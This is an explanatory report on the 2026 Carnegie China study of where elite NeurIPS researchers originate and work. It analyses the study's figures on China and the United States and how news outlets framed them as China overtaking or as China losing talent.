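# How the 2026 Carnegie China study of AI researchers was received in the debate over US–China competition

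## What the Carnegie China study measured and found

*Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, compares the United States and China in artificial intelligence (AI) by their researchers rather than by the more usual measures of chips, computing power, money and models. Carnegie China, a research centre of the Washington think tank the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published it on 23 September 2026. Ma and Yang took researchers with papers at one leading machine-learning conference in 2025 and recorded where each had taken a first degree and where each now worked. They found 41% working in China and 34% in the United States, compared with 27% and 46% in 2022.

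Based on these findings, some news outlets reported that China had overtaken the United States as the place where top AI researchers work, while others reported that China still loses far more of them than it attracts. Both statements are correct and follow from the same data.

The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) identifies Ma as Carnegie China's director. In their introduction, Ma and Yang explain why they count researchers. Every few months, they write, an American laboratory releases a new frontier model (one of the most capable available), and a Chinese open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt, follows close behind. Since a small group of scientists drives that progress, they treat the contest over models as "essentially a proxy competition for talent".

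### The conference and the earlier tracker

The conference is NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems. It began in Denver in November 1987 with around 600 scientists and 90 papers, according to *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026). It is now the largest of the three major machine-learning conferences, with 7,896 main-track papers in 2026, against 6,352 at ICML and 5,355 at ICLR. In computer science, a conference paper is peer reviewed and carries the weight that a journal article has in most other sciences, so a list of accepted NeurIPS authors is a reasonable first attempt at a list of people doing respected research.

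MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute in Chicago, used the conference this way before Carnegie China did. MacroPolo (2019) sorted the NeurIPS 2018 papers by their authors' country of origin, the country where they attended graduate school and the place where they then studied or worked. By its count, Chinese-born researchers did only about 9% of the most elite research. In 2020 MacroPolo began a regular series, the Global AI Talent Tracker, starting with the 2019 conference. The first edition, which Matt Sheehan co-wrote, used a sample of 675 researchers, according to Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

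The second edition, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), covered NeurIPS 2022, which accepted 2,671 papers, about a quarter of those submitted. MacroPolo used the papers' authors as a stand-in for roughly the top 20% of AI researchers. The United States was still the leading place for them to work, but the share with an undergraduate degree from China rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022. MacroPolo also found that researchers were moving less, with 42% working outside their home country in 2022, down 13 percentage points from 2019.

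Ma and Yang present their study as the third edition of the tracker from MacroPolo, which closed in 2025, using the same method and the same conference. They say the series is the only continuous record of elite AI researchers over the past six years, and they call these researchers the "Navy Seals" of the field. The conference had more than doubled in size since the tracker's second edition, to 5,823 accepted papers with 25,677 authors.

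### How Ma and Yang traced the researchers

Counting where authors work is fairly easy because their papers list their institutions. AI World did this for every accepted paper at NeurIPS 2025 and found research increasingly concentrated around Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco. Finding out where authors come from takes more work because papers don't list their bachelor's degrees.

Ma and Yang got that information from OpenReview, the website NeurIPS uses to handle submissions, where researchers enter their own career histories in their profiles. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Ma and Yang used AI coding tools to process the profiles and had humans check the results. They kept the 10,280 authors, 40% of the total, whose education they could follow from the first degree through graduate school.

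For the second edition, MacroPolo drew a much smaller random sample than the one used in the third. The earlier sample's size can be calculated from figures in *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (2026), a report in 헤럴드경제 미주판, the American edition of a Korean business daily, that gives many of the study's exact counts. The 2022 sample included 1,460 researchers with Chinese first degrees, who made up 46.3% of the total, so it held about 3,150 people. The new sample is more than three times as large, but it is not random because it excludes authors with incomplete profiles, which affects how well it represents the rest.

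### Four definitions

Ma and Yang define a researcher's *origin* as the country where they earned their first degree. They use it in place of nationality, which OpenReview profiles do not reliably list. The two match for most people, but the exceptions include some of the best-known researchers in the field. Fei-Fei Li, who co-founded the company World Labs, grew up in Sichuan but took her first degree at Princeton, so her origin is the US. Kaiming He, lead author of the ResNet paper on training very deep neural networks, studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and is now a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), so his origin is China and his workplace is in the US.

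A country's *workplace share* is the percentage of all tracked researchers who work there, wherever they come from. This is the measure on which China passed the United States.

The *retention rate* is narrower. It is the percentage of researchers originating in a country who work in that same country. Someone who leaves and comes back still counts as retained. Yang Zhilin, who runs the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI, took a first degree at Tsinghua and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh before founding the company in China, and counts the same as a colleague who never left. A rising Chinese retention rate can therefore mean either that fewer graduates go abroad or that more of them return.

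*Net gain* or *net loss* is the number of tracked researchers who work in a country minus the number who originate there. It doesn't measure change from one year to the next, so a country can have a net loss in every edition even if the share of tracked researchers who work there rises each time.

### The results for 2022 and 2025

The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the workplace shares to one decimal place, and 헤럴드경제 미주판 does the same for origin and retention.

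| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 46.4% | 34.2% |
| Work in China | 27.1% | 40.6% |
| US origin | 19.8% | 13.3% |
| Chinese origin | 46.3% | 57.4% |
| Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 56.6% | 68.7% |
| Chinese-origin researchers who work in the United States | 31.8% | 21.2% |
| Chinese-origin researchers in the US for each US-origin researcher in China | 46 | 30 |

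The United States kept 88.7% of its own researchers in 2025, the highest retention rate of any country or region in the study, followed by South Korea, China and Europe. The United States also had the largest net gain, 2,145 people, while China had the largest net loss, 1,729.

The ranking of institutions changed along with the totals. In 2022 Google ranked first, and eight of the top ten institutions were in the United States, including Microsoft and Meta. By 2025 Peking University and Tsinghua held the top two places, and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the University of Science and Technology of China and Zhejiang University had also entered the top ten. The four American institutions in the top ten were MIT, Stanford, Google and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Google had fallen to seventh and was the only company left on the list.

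### How the numbers fit together

Carnegie China did not do the calculations that follow, which use its published figures. Most of those figures are rounded, so the last digit of a result may be inaccurate.

In 2025, about 57% of the researchers in the sample originated in China, and 69% of those had stayed or returned, making up about 39% of the whole sample. China's workplace share was 41%, so nearly everyone working in China had originated there. About 13% of the sample originated in the United States, and 89% of those had stayed or returned, making up about 12% of the whole sample. The US workplace share was 34%, so roughly two thirds of the researchers working in the United States had come from elsewhere.

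헤럴드경제 미주판 also reports how many people moved into and out of each country, so the analysis can be repeated with headcounts instead of percentages. Subtraction gives the numbers of people who stayed and the number of US origin.

| Researchers in 2025 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Originate in the country | 5,903 | 1,369 |
| Stay or return to work there | 4,056 | 1,214 |
| Work elsewhere | 1,847 | 155 |
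| Arrive from other countries | 118 | 2,300 |
| Work in the country in total | 4,174 | 3,514 |
| Net gain or loss | −1,729 | +2,145 |

Of the 4,174 researchers in China, 97% took their first degree there. Of the 5,903 in the United States, 65% took theirs abroad. The largest group of these came from China, about 1,250 people, or 21.2% of all the researchers in the United States.

The table supports both headlines. "China overtakes" compares the 4,174 researchers working in China with the 3,514 working in the United States. "China loses talent" compares the same 4,174 with the 5,903 researchers China trained. Net gain is a country's workplace share minus its origin share, which gives a loss of 16 percentage points for China (41 minus 57) and a gain of 21 for the United States (34 minus 13). China loses the most researchers and still employs the most because it trains so many more than any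 other country. Even after losing almost a third of them, it can employ more than the United States, which trains 13% of the total and recruits the rest of its workforce.

#### Why China's share rose

China's home-grown workforce rose from 26% of the sample in 2022 (46.3% times 56.6%) to 39% in 2025. If China had produced its larger 2025 share of researchers but retained them at the 2022 rate, the 26% would have risen by about 6 points. If it had produced the 2022 share but retained them at the 2025 rate, the increase would have been a little under 6 points. The remaining point or so comes from the two changes acting together, since a higher retention rate adds more when there are more researchers to retain. Producing more researchers and keeping more of them therefore each account for about half of the rise, while newcomers from other countries contributed almost nothing.

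Neither change alone would have put China ahead of the United States. China's workplace share would have reached about 34% if only the share of researchers who began at Chinese universities had grown, and about 33% if only retention had grown. Both are below the actual American share of 34.2%, which would have been higher in either case because the researchers missing from China would have been working elsewhere. Visa rules and salaries mostly affect where graduates go. They do much less to explain why so many more NeurIPS authors began at Chinese universities, since people who published in 2025 had generally started their first degrees years earlier.

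#### Why the US share fell

Chinese researchers who would once have worked in the United States but now work in China account for only a small part of the American decline. Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States fell from 14.7% of the whole sample in 2022 to 12.2% in 2025, a drop of 2.5 percentage points. The share of all researchers working in the United States fell by 12.2 points. Americans and people from third countries therefore account for nearly four fifths of the decline.

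The American share fell even though the number of authors working in the United States grew, because the number working in China grew much faster. Accepted papers rose from 2,671 to 5,823 between the two conferences. If the number of authors grew in proportion, the number working in the United States rose by about 60% and the number working in China more than tripled. These estimates are rough, and both would be higher if the average paper now has more authors than it used to.

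The same effect explains why the Carnegie Endowment study found both that a smaller share of China's researchers go to the United States than before and that Chinese-origin researchers make up a larger share of those working there, by 4 percentage points. The rest of the American workforce lost share faster than its Chinese-origin part did. Chinese-origin researchers accounted for 14.7 of the American workforce's 46.4 percentage points in 2022, or 32%, and 12.2 of its 34.2 points in 2025, or 36%.

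It also puts the study's own subtitle in a different light. Ma and Yang write there that the two countries are pulling further ahead of everyone else, both as sources of top AI researchers and as places that draw them. As a statement about the two countries together this holds: their combined share of origin rose from 66% to 71%, and their combined workplace share from 73.5% to just under 75%. For the United States taken separately it does not, since both of its shares fell. Even its net gain, still the largest in the world, shrank from about 27% of the sample to 21%. China's net loss shrank too, from 19% to 17%. (The head counts of 2,145 and 1,729 cannot be set against those of 2022, because the sample then was less than a third of the size.)

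#### How firm the figures are

The main changes are far too large for sampling error to explain. The 2022 sample had about 3,150 people, so the sampling error in a workplace share would normally be less than 2 points in either direction, perhaps slightly more because co-authors tend to work in the same place. The workplace shares changed by 12 and 13 points. Chinese retention also rose by 12 points, and that rise is about as unlikely to be due to chance.

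The 30-to-1 ratio deserves much less weight. It compares Chinese-origin researchers in the United States with US-origin researchers in China, and the second group is very small. In 2025 the first group had about 1,250 people, which implies about 42 in the second. In 2022 the groups had about 460 and 10. One more or one fewer US-origin researcher in China in the 2022 sample would have changed that year's ratio by four or five. Sampling chance alone could have produced a 2022 ratio anywhere from about 25 to 1 to about 95 to 1, so the fall from 46 to 1 in 2022 to 30 to 1 in 2025 may not reflect any real change. The ratio does show that movement between the two countries was almost entirely from China to the United States in both years.

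The study's figures for 2022 differ from those of its MacroPolo predecessor. The gap is small for the share of researchers of Chinese origin, which is 46% in the new edition and 47% in MacroPolo, but wider for the American workforce. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites the Paulson Institute's figure that 38% of top AI researchers at US organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. The new edition's percentages imply 32% for the same year. Ma and Yang may have recalculated the older data, or the two counts may define "US organisations" differently. The study's latest figure for the Chinese-origin share of the American workforce is 36%, which is a rise of 4 points from 32% but a fall of 2 points from 38%.

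*The Economist* independently counted researchers by origin and found that 29% of NeurIPS authors had started out in China in 2019 and 51% in 2025, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of an article that Ma wrote for *The Washington Post*. Nine of the ten universities that had produced the most authors were Chinese. Tsinghua alone had trained 4% of the authors, compared with 1% for MIT, the highest-placed American university. The Carnegie China study found a similar rise, but the 57% in its sample is 6 points higher than *The Economist*'s 51%. This gap matters more than its size suggests, because the study's results on where researchers work depend heavily on their origin. If 51% is the better figure, and researchers of each origin are divided between countries as they are in Ma and Yang's data, China and the United States would each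 have had about 36% of the researchers in 2025.

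## The first reading: China has overtaken the United States

In the first week after publication, news outlets mostly led with Carnegie China's own result, that China had moved ahead of the United States. Even a tie in 2025 would have ended a large American lead.

### The first week of coverage

On 23 September, the day the study came out, the technology news site The Information published a briefing headlined "China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds". The briefing began with the explanation that Chinese researchers had "increasingly opted to stay" at home, making China the top destination for elite AI talent, and then gave the workplace shares for 2022 and 2025.

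That explanation is about half right, because the growing share of researchers who start out in China matters as much as retention. "Destination" is an odd word for a country whose researchers are nearly all home-grown. It may come from the tracker's second edition, in which MacroPolo called the United States "the top destination for top-tier AI talent to work". The word suited the United States because it recruited most of its researchers from abroad.

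The News International, a Pakistani English-language daily, followed on 25 September with "China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers". Pareesa Afreen opened the article by saying that Silicon Valley's pull on China's top AI minds "is fading fast". Afreen gave the share of researchers working in each country, the growth in researchers of Chinese origin and the rise in China's retention of researchers, and added near the end that the United States still leads in attracting researchers who move abroad.

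Afreen left out the size of that American advantage and the American retention rate, so readers who learn that China now keeps 69% of its researchers have nothing to compare that figure with. Afreen also mistakenly wrote that the number of US-based researchers with a Chinese first degree rose by 4 percentage points last year. Their share of the American workforce rose by 4 points over three years.

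RT, the Russian state broadcaster, published a three-paragraph article about the study on its Spanish-language site on 26 September. The full headline of RT en Español's *Carrera por la IA* (2026) translates as "AI race: study exposes China's uncomfortable advantage over the US". The article's figures are accurate, but every comparison it makes for 2025 favours China. It omits both countries' retention rates, the American net gain and the 30-to-1 ratio, so readers could not tell from it that Chinese researchers move to the United States.

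RT also reported that elite researchers now "prefer" to work in China. Ma and Yang recorded where people work, not where they would like to work. These can differ, especially when visa rules keep some researchers out of one of the two countries. RT en Español also described the United States as falling behind in training elite researchers, based only on where they earned their first degrees. By that measure, a researcher with a bachelor's degree from Tsinghua and a doctorate from Stanford counts as trained entirely in China.

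The Next Web, another technology news site, published Stan's article on 28 September with two headlines. The one displayed on the page was "More elite AI researchers now work in China than in the US, study finds", which the study supports. The one coded into the page for link previews was "China overtakes the US in elite AI talent", which is vaguer and partly out of date. If "talent" means where researchers come from, China was already far ahead in 2022, and the lead has changed only in where they work.

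The Next Web published the fullest account of the study that week. Stan explained how Ma and Yang built the sample and reported that the United States keeps 89% of its own researchers and Europe 60%. Stan also noted that the United States still draws people from abroad, but spent two sentences on this and didn't give either country's net gain or loss.

### How Phoenix presented the result in China

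On 19 November, eight weeks after the study, the Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网) published *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), whose headline means "Washington Post: six in ten of the global AI elite come from China, and the strongest papers all come from China too".

Ma, the study's co-author, wrote the newspaper article to argue for looser US visa rules. It therefore gives the findings no independent support, though the newspaper's name makes it look like an American verdict on the study. The claim about the strongest papers has even weaker support. Phoenix's only evidence is ResNet, a paper Kaiming He and colleagues wrote at Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory in Beijing. *Nature* has identified the paper as the most cited research of this century.

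Phoenix (凤凰网) reported that 41% of the researchers work in China, but left out the 34% who work in the United States and China's net loss of researchers. It put the rise in retention under a subheading that calls keeping talent "the real reversal". It also noted that, according to a leaked list, half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China, and that *The Economist* found that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 held at least one degree from a Chinese university. Phoenix presented these researchers as proof of how much American AI owes to China, but they work in the United States and could equally illustrate its ability to attract talent.

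The page's other title, for browsers and search engines, states that nearly 60% of top AI talent took a first degree in China and that "41% ultimately stayed to work in China". The 41% is China's share of all the tracked researchers in the world, but a reader could easily mistake it for the share of its graduates that China keeps, which is 69%.

Some Chinese commentary was more sceptical. In July, two months before the study appeared, two charts were circulating on Chinese social media. One showed China passing the United States by 2025 as the leading workplace for top AI researchers, and the other gave MacroPolo's finding that 47% of them had first degrees from China. Many people concluded that Chinese AI had surpassed American AI in every area. In *中国AI真的超过美国了吗？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business and technology site 虎嗅网, Xi Chunying replied that the trend was real but the conclusion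 did not follow. In Xi's view, the first chart described research activity at one conference and the second described where people had studied, and neither measured a country's overall strength in AI.

### The case that China has overtaken

Researchers write papers, teach students and build products in the country where they work, regardless of where they were educated. The share of researchers working in each country therefore directly shows which country has more of them available. China's share already excludes researchers who have left, so its loss of talent is not a reason to lower the figure.

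The speed of the change is striking. An American lead of 19 points became a Chinese lead of 6, a swing of nearly 26 points between two conferences three years apart. At the top of the institution ranking Peking University replaced Google. (The ranking is weaker evidence than the shares, because a company can drop down such a list simply by publishing less.)

China is also less vulnerable to decisions made in other countries. Most of the tracked researchers in the United States came from abroad, and a change in visa rules or in relations with China could reduce their number within a few years. China has almost no foreign recruits to lose, so its workforce would shrink mainly if its own graduates started leaving at the old rate again.

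The supply of those graduates also looks unlikely to run out. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. Someone who graduated that year and went straight into a doctorate would have been finishing around the time of NeurIPS 2025. Most of those graduates will never work on AI, but China's pool is more than three times as large as that of the United States.

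China also leads in other counts. The first chart that 虎嗅网 discussed classified NeurIPS first authors by institution, a simpler method that does not require their educational history, and China led there too by 2025. 凤凰网 reports that the research-data company Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. Among Ma and Yang's researchers, the ratio is only 1.2 to 1. The two sources define a researcher differently, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that China's advantage is much smaller among authors at a leading conference than in the field as a whole.

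This reading is weakest in its claim that China is now ahead. The 6-point lead depends on a sample with a higher share of researchers of Chinese origin than *The Economist* found, and it would disappear if *The Economist*'s figure were used. It is therefore safer to say that China has caught up than that it has overtaken the United States. Either way, the United States no longer has the lead it had in 2022.

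### Ma's push and pull

According to The News International, Ma attributed the shift to both push and pull factors. Ma said China had built a "formidable" AI industry around companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and that pay there was now "pretty comparable" to pay in Silicon Valley. Afreen does not say where or to whom Ma said this. Neither phrase is in the study's key takeaways, and both sound like answers to an interviewer.

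The study gives the same account more cautiously. Ma and Yang give two "likely" reasons why more Chinese researchers are staying: graduates can find jobs more easily in China's booming AI industry, and tighter visa rules make it harder for them to go to the United States. They do not mention pay. Their data are career histories, which show where people went but not why, so "likely" is the right word. Afreen dropped the word and wrote that retention had improved "thanks to" better opportunities at home and tighter US visa policy.

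There is some evidence for the pull. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), citing the Chinese outlet Tech Planet, reports annual packages of up to 20 million yuan, about $2.8 million, for elite specialists. That is the top of the range and the article gives no American salaries, so it isn't evidence that pay is generally comparable. It is better evidence of demand. In the past year, nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's Seed team, which builds foundation models, and about 30 of them joined Tencent, a rival. An experienced researcher who is unhappy at one large Chinese company can evidently find work at another. However, a recruiter cited in the article estimates that only about a dozen companies in China can still afford heavy pre-training, the costly first stage of building a large model, so the most ambitious jobs are concentrated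 at a few companies.

Company pay can explain only part of the change, because the Chinese institutions in the study's top ten are all universities. High salaries at DeepSeek might persuade a student who hopes to work there to take a doctorate in Beijing instead of California, but they do not directly affect what a professor at Peking University earns.

The News International offers Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's chief executive, as an example of the trend, but the dates do not fit. Yang finished a doctorate in 2019 and went back to China, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), and so cannot have contributed to the change since the 2022 count. Yang's reasons for returning do not fit well either. Apple wanted to hire Yang, and postdoctoral positions at Stanford and MIT were open, but Yang's supervisor, Russ Salakhutdinov, recalled that Yang would have regretted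 never trying to start a company. The chance to found a company drew Yang back, and neither a visa refusal nor a matching salary had much to do with it.

Ma and Yang cite a presidential proclamation from mid-2020 as evidence of tighter visa rules. It suspended entry for certain Chinese students and researchers, and was already in force in 2022, when 32% of Chinese-origin researchers were working in the United States, so it does not easily explain why that share fell later. It could still explain part of the fall, because it mainly affects people starting graduate school. A student who could not begin an American doctorate in 2021 might not have appeared at NeurIPS until 2024 or 2025, and would then have appeared as a researcher in China.

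Some other measures in the coverage are too recent to have affected the 2025 figures. The News International mentions exit restrictions that China introduced on 15 September 2026 for people who break its export controls. Stan mentions the Trump administration's proposal, still pending when the article appeared, to charge $103,265 for new H-1B visas, the main American visa for skilled workers. Both could affect the next edition of the study.

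### Is the American pull "fading fast"?

In the study, the Chinese-origin share of the American workforce rose by 4 points, but only because the other groups shrank faster. The share is therefore a poor measure of how strongly the United States attracts Chinese talent. Its rise is weak evidence against Afreen's opening line, although Ma and Yang themselves call the United States a magnet for Chinese talent.

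To measure how strongly the United States attracts Chinese researchers, one has to ask what share of all of them work there. That share fell from 31.8% in 2022 to 21.2% three years later, a drop of one third. The number working in the United States almost certainly grew, however. If authors increased in line with accepted papers, about 80% more Chinese-origin authors were working there at the time of the later conference. On the same assumption, the United States accounted for only about 15% of the net increase in Chinese-origin authors, about half its 2022 share of the total, while China accounted for about 76%.

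Migration figures also support this reading. According to Fortune (2026), a Stanford report found that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, though more were still arriving than leaving. The figure covers scholars from every country, so the decline may have causes unrelated to China.

By contrast, the Chinese researchers who had already settled in the United States mostly stayed. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment followed 100 who were at American organisations when they published at NeurIPS in 2019. KrASIA reports that by 2025, 87 of them were still in the United States, ten had gone back to China and three had moved elsewhere. That is an average loss of about two people a year, so the country's pull on these researchers is not fading fast.

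"Fading fast" is therefore a fair description for Chinese graduates who have yet to choose a country, but a poor one for those already working in America. "Silicon Valley" is less fair, because Ma and Yang counted researchers across the United States, and three of the four American institutions in their top ten are universities, two of them far from California.

### Workplaces, producers and employers

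Stan describes the institution ranking as a list of workplaces, with KAIST, the South Korean science and technology university, in third place. The study's text is less clear. Ma and Yang write that KAIST now ranks third "in terms of producing top AI talent", which sounds like a ranking of where researchers were educated. 헤럴드경제 미주판 interpreted it that way and told Korean readers that KAIST had climbed from 15th to third among institutions that produce AI talent.

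The ranking cannot show where researchers studied, because it put Google first in 2022 and Google awards no degrees. *The Economist*'s ranking by first degree also looks very different, with nine Chinese universities in its top ten compared with five in Carnegie China's. Stan's description must therefore be the right one. "Producing" makes sense only in the loose way that a laboratory produces researchers when its members publish.

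Peking University's first place is in a ranking of workplaces, so it is evidence for the newer claim that researchers trained in China now do their research there. A ranking of where researchers studied would only confirm that China trains the most of them, which was already true in 2022.

The study uses the phrase "working in". The Information also writes that researchers "work in" China, as does RT en Español after its first sentence. Stan does too, though it describes the career histories as running from first degree to "current employer". None of the headlines uses the word "employ". The News International has "top workplace" in its headline, but the line beneath says China "employed 41% of elite AI researchers last year", and the opening paragraph uses "employed" again. That word implies that all these researchers have jobs, but a university at the top of the ranking may owe much of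 its place to doctoral students.

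## The second reading: the United States still attracts and China does not

On 6 October, thirteen days after Carnegie China published the study, The New York Times ran an article by the reporter Zeyi Yang that drew the opposite conclusion from it. Yang looked at whether China can recruit researchers from abroad and found that it mostly cannot.

### From The New York Times to IANS

The Straits Times republished the article in Singapore on 8 October 2026 under the headline *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers*. According to the accompanying summary, for every 30 Chinese AI researchers in the United States in 2025, only one person in China had "made the opposite journey".

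Zeyi Yang opens by contrasting the two governments. Under the Trump administration, American companies find it harder to bring in researchers from abroad, while China treats recruiting top scientists as a national goal and, over the past two years, has created a visa for them and offered "lucrative research grants". China's effort makes it newsworthy that so few foreigners work there, which the workplace shares that led the first week's coverage did not show.

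The Star also republished the article, and on 12 October the Indian news agency IANS wrote its own report from The Star's copy. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) credits The Star and the Carnegie Endowment, but it leaves out much of the study and doesn't mention The New York Times or Zeyi Yang. Prokerala, an Indian news site, posted IANS's text a minute after the agency did.

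| Finding in the study | What IANS reported |
|---|---|
| 41% of the researchers work in China and 34% in the United States, against 27% and 46% in 2022 | Nothing |
| 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for each US-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022 | 30 to 1, without the earlier figure |
| China's retention rate rose from 57% to 69% | China is "increasingly successful" at keeping its own researchers, without figures |
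| The Chinese-origin share of the US workforce rose by 4 points | An increase, without a figure and in ambiguous words |
| A US net gain and a Chinese net loss | Nothing |

The IANS report gives only one number from the study's results, the 30. It omits Carnegie China's first result, that more of these researchers now work in China than in the United States. RT's article did the opposite and left out everything that favoured the United States. IANS was less one-sided, since it does mention China's success in keeping its own graduates.

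IANS's opening sentence says the study found China struggling to attract foreigners "even as it ramps up recruitment efforts" with visas and grants. The study's key takeaways do not mention Chinese visas or grants for foreigners. Those details came from Zeyi Yang's article, and IANS attributed them to the study. IANS also concludes that Beijing's efforts have had limited success, but the study measured only how few foreigners work in China, not whether the incentives work.

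### What the 30-to-1 ratio measures

The ratio sets about 1,250 researchers of Chinese origin working in the United States against about 42 of US origin working in China.

The ratio compares two stocks of people built up over decades, not moves made in 2025. A professor who left Beijing for California in 1998 counts in the 1,250 just as a doctoral student who arrived last year does. A stock can stay large long after the flow into it has slowed. According to the Stanford report that Fortune covered in April, the United States is home to the most AI researchers and developers "by far", but the flow of them into the country "is dramatically slowing".

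The Straits Times's "opposite journey" and IANS's "reverse move" both describe people moving between the countries, but the ratio compares the number of people of each origin who are in the other country. Carnegie China invited the mistake. On its page, the Carnegie Endowment labels the ratio a balance of "talent flows" and calls it "largely a one-way flow of talent", although the line beneath, which gives the 2022 figure, describes it correctly.

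The word "reverse" is a bigger problem because many of the people who move from the United States to China are Chinese graduates going home, and the ratio excludes them all. Yang Zhilin made the journey IANS describes, from Pittsburgh to Beijing, but is not among the 42.

Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up allows a rough estimate of how many people this omits. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions in 2019, it found ten working for Chinese institutions six years later. If the 1,250 now in the United States left at the same rate, about 125 would go to China over six years, three times the 42 US-origin researchers the study found there.

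Data on the staff of a single Chinese company suggest the same. *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Johnston and Zegart, 2026) traces the careers of the people who contributed to DeepSeek's research papers. Eighty of them had held a US affiliation at some point, and most of those 80 are now in China. Among contributors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. The head count is more useful than this percentage, which is weak evidence about Chinese researchers in general because people who write papers for a Chinese company are more likely than most to live in China. An earlier Hoover Institution report on DeepSeek, which Fortune also describes, used the phrase "one-way" too, but for knowledge moving from the United States to China.

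#### Correcting for the size of the two groups

Even as a comparison of stocks, the 30-to-1 ratio exaggerates the difference between the two countries' pull, because the sample contains far more Chinese-origin researchers (57%) than US-origin researchers (13%). If both groups were equally likely to be working in the other country, there would still be about 4.4 (57 ÷ 13) Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for each US-origin researcher in China.

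Dividing 30 by 4.4 gives a little under 7. The head counts give the same result, since 21.2% of Chinese-origin researchers work in the United States and about 3.1% of US-origin researchers (42 of 1,369) work in China. A Chinese-origin researcher is therefore about seven times as likely as a US-origin one to be working in the other country, not thirty times.

Seven to one is still very lopsided, but the imbalance was far greater in 2022. The uncorrected ratio then was 46 to 1, and the Chinese-origin group was only 2.3 times the size of the American one, so the corrected ratio was about 20 to 1. The correction also strengthens the evidence for a decline. The uncorrected fall from 46 to 30 could be an accident of sampling, since the 2022 figure depended on about ten people in China. After the correction, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 11 to 41 for 2022 and 5 to 10 for 2025. The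 ranges do not overlap, so the imbalance probably did shrink. IANS left out the 2022 ratio, so its readers could not tell that the imbalance may have shrunk.

### Which share rose?

According to IANS, Ma said that "the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States actually increased" over three years, which defied expectations that political tension and tighter immigration rules would reduce the movement of talent. The quoted phrase is ambiguous, and only one of its two meanings is true.

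The phrase can mean the Chinese-origin share of AI researchers working in the United States, which rose to 36% (1,250 of 3,514). It can also mean the share of all Chinese-origin researchers who have gone to work in the United States, which fell to 21% (1,250 of 5,903). The ambiguity arose later. Ma and Yang's own sentence clearly has the first meaning, because it gives the Chinese-origin share "among AI researchers working in the United States".

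Sheehan and Zhuang give figures from the 2019 conference that extend both series back another three years. These figures cover people at US institutions, a slightly different measure from people working in the country.

| Chinese-origin researchers in the United States | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a share of all researchers in the United States | 27% | 32% | 36% |
| As a share of all Chinese-origin researchers | 56% | 32% | 21% |

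In 2022, Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States made up the same share of the American workforce as of all Chinese-origin researchers, because the two groups happened to be the same size. The Chinese-origin group has since grown much faster, so those working in the United States make up a larger share of the American workforce and a smaller share of the Chinese-origin group.

Even the rise in the first row disappears if MacroPolo's original figure of 38% for 2022 is the right starting point. Americans made up 37% of the researchers working in the United States in that count, just behind those of Chinese origin, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*. The two groups are still almost level in the new data, with about 1,250 people of Chinese origin and 1,214 of US origin.

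The second row bears on the inference that IANS draws. One would expect stricter visa rules to reduce the fraction of Chinese researchers who go to the United States, and that fraction fell by a third between 2022 and 2025. In a separate count by *The Economist*, reported in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, nearly 70% of researchers with Chinese first degrees stayed in China in 2025, more than double the share in 2019. Both results are consistent with the expectation, though neither proves that visa rules were the cause.

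### The case that only the United States attracts

This reading has much stronger support than the ratio that made it famous. Researchers from third countries are a better test because neither China nor the United States has a home advantage among them. Carnegie China did not publish a comparison for this group, but its head counts are enough to calculate one.

Tracked researchers who took their first degrees outside China and the United States are about fourteen times as likely to work in the United States as in China. There are about 3,010 of them. Of the 2,300 people who came to the United States from abroad, about 1,250 came from China, which leaves 1,050 from third countries, or 35% of the group. Of the 118 who came to China from abroad, about 42 came from the United States, which leaves 76, or 2.5%.

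The 76 may be too high, because a Chinese citizen who took a first degree in London or Toronto and then a job in Shanghai counts as a foreign arrival. Some of the 42 from the United States may also be Chinese students who went home. The workforce of 4,174 could therefore include well under 118 foreign nationals.

Pay is one likely reason for the gap. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Times Higher Education (*Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*, 2026) that Silicon Valley packages are frequently double or triple those at China's large technology companies, though Chinese offers are catching up. Beside that, Ma's description of pay as "pretty comparable" looks optimistic. Settling permanently is also easier in the United States, which issues about a million green cards a year, while China grants permanent status to few foreigners. The Asia Pacific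 Foundation of Canada's *China Launches New Visa Program to Attract Foreign Talent* lists this among the reasons foreigners hesitate to move to China, along with Mandarin being the main language of work.

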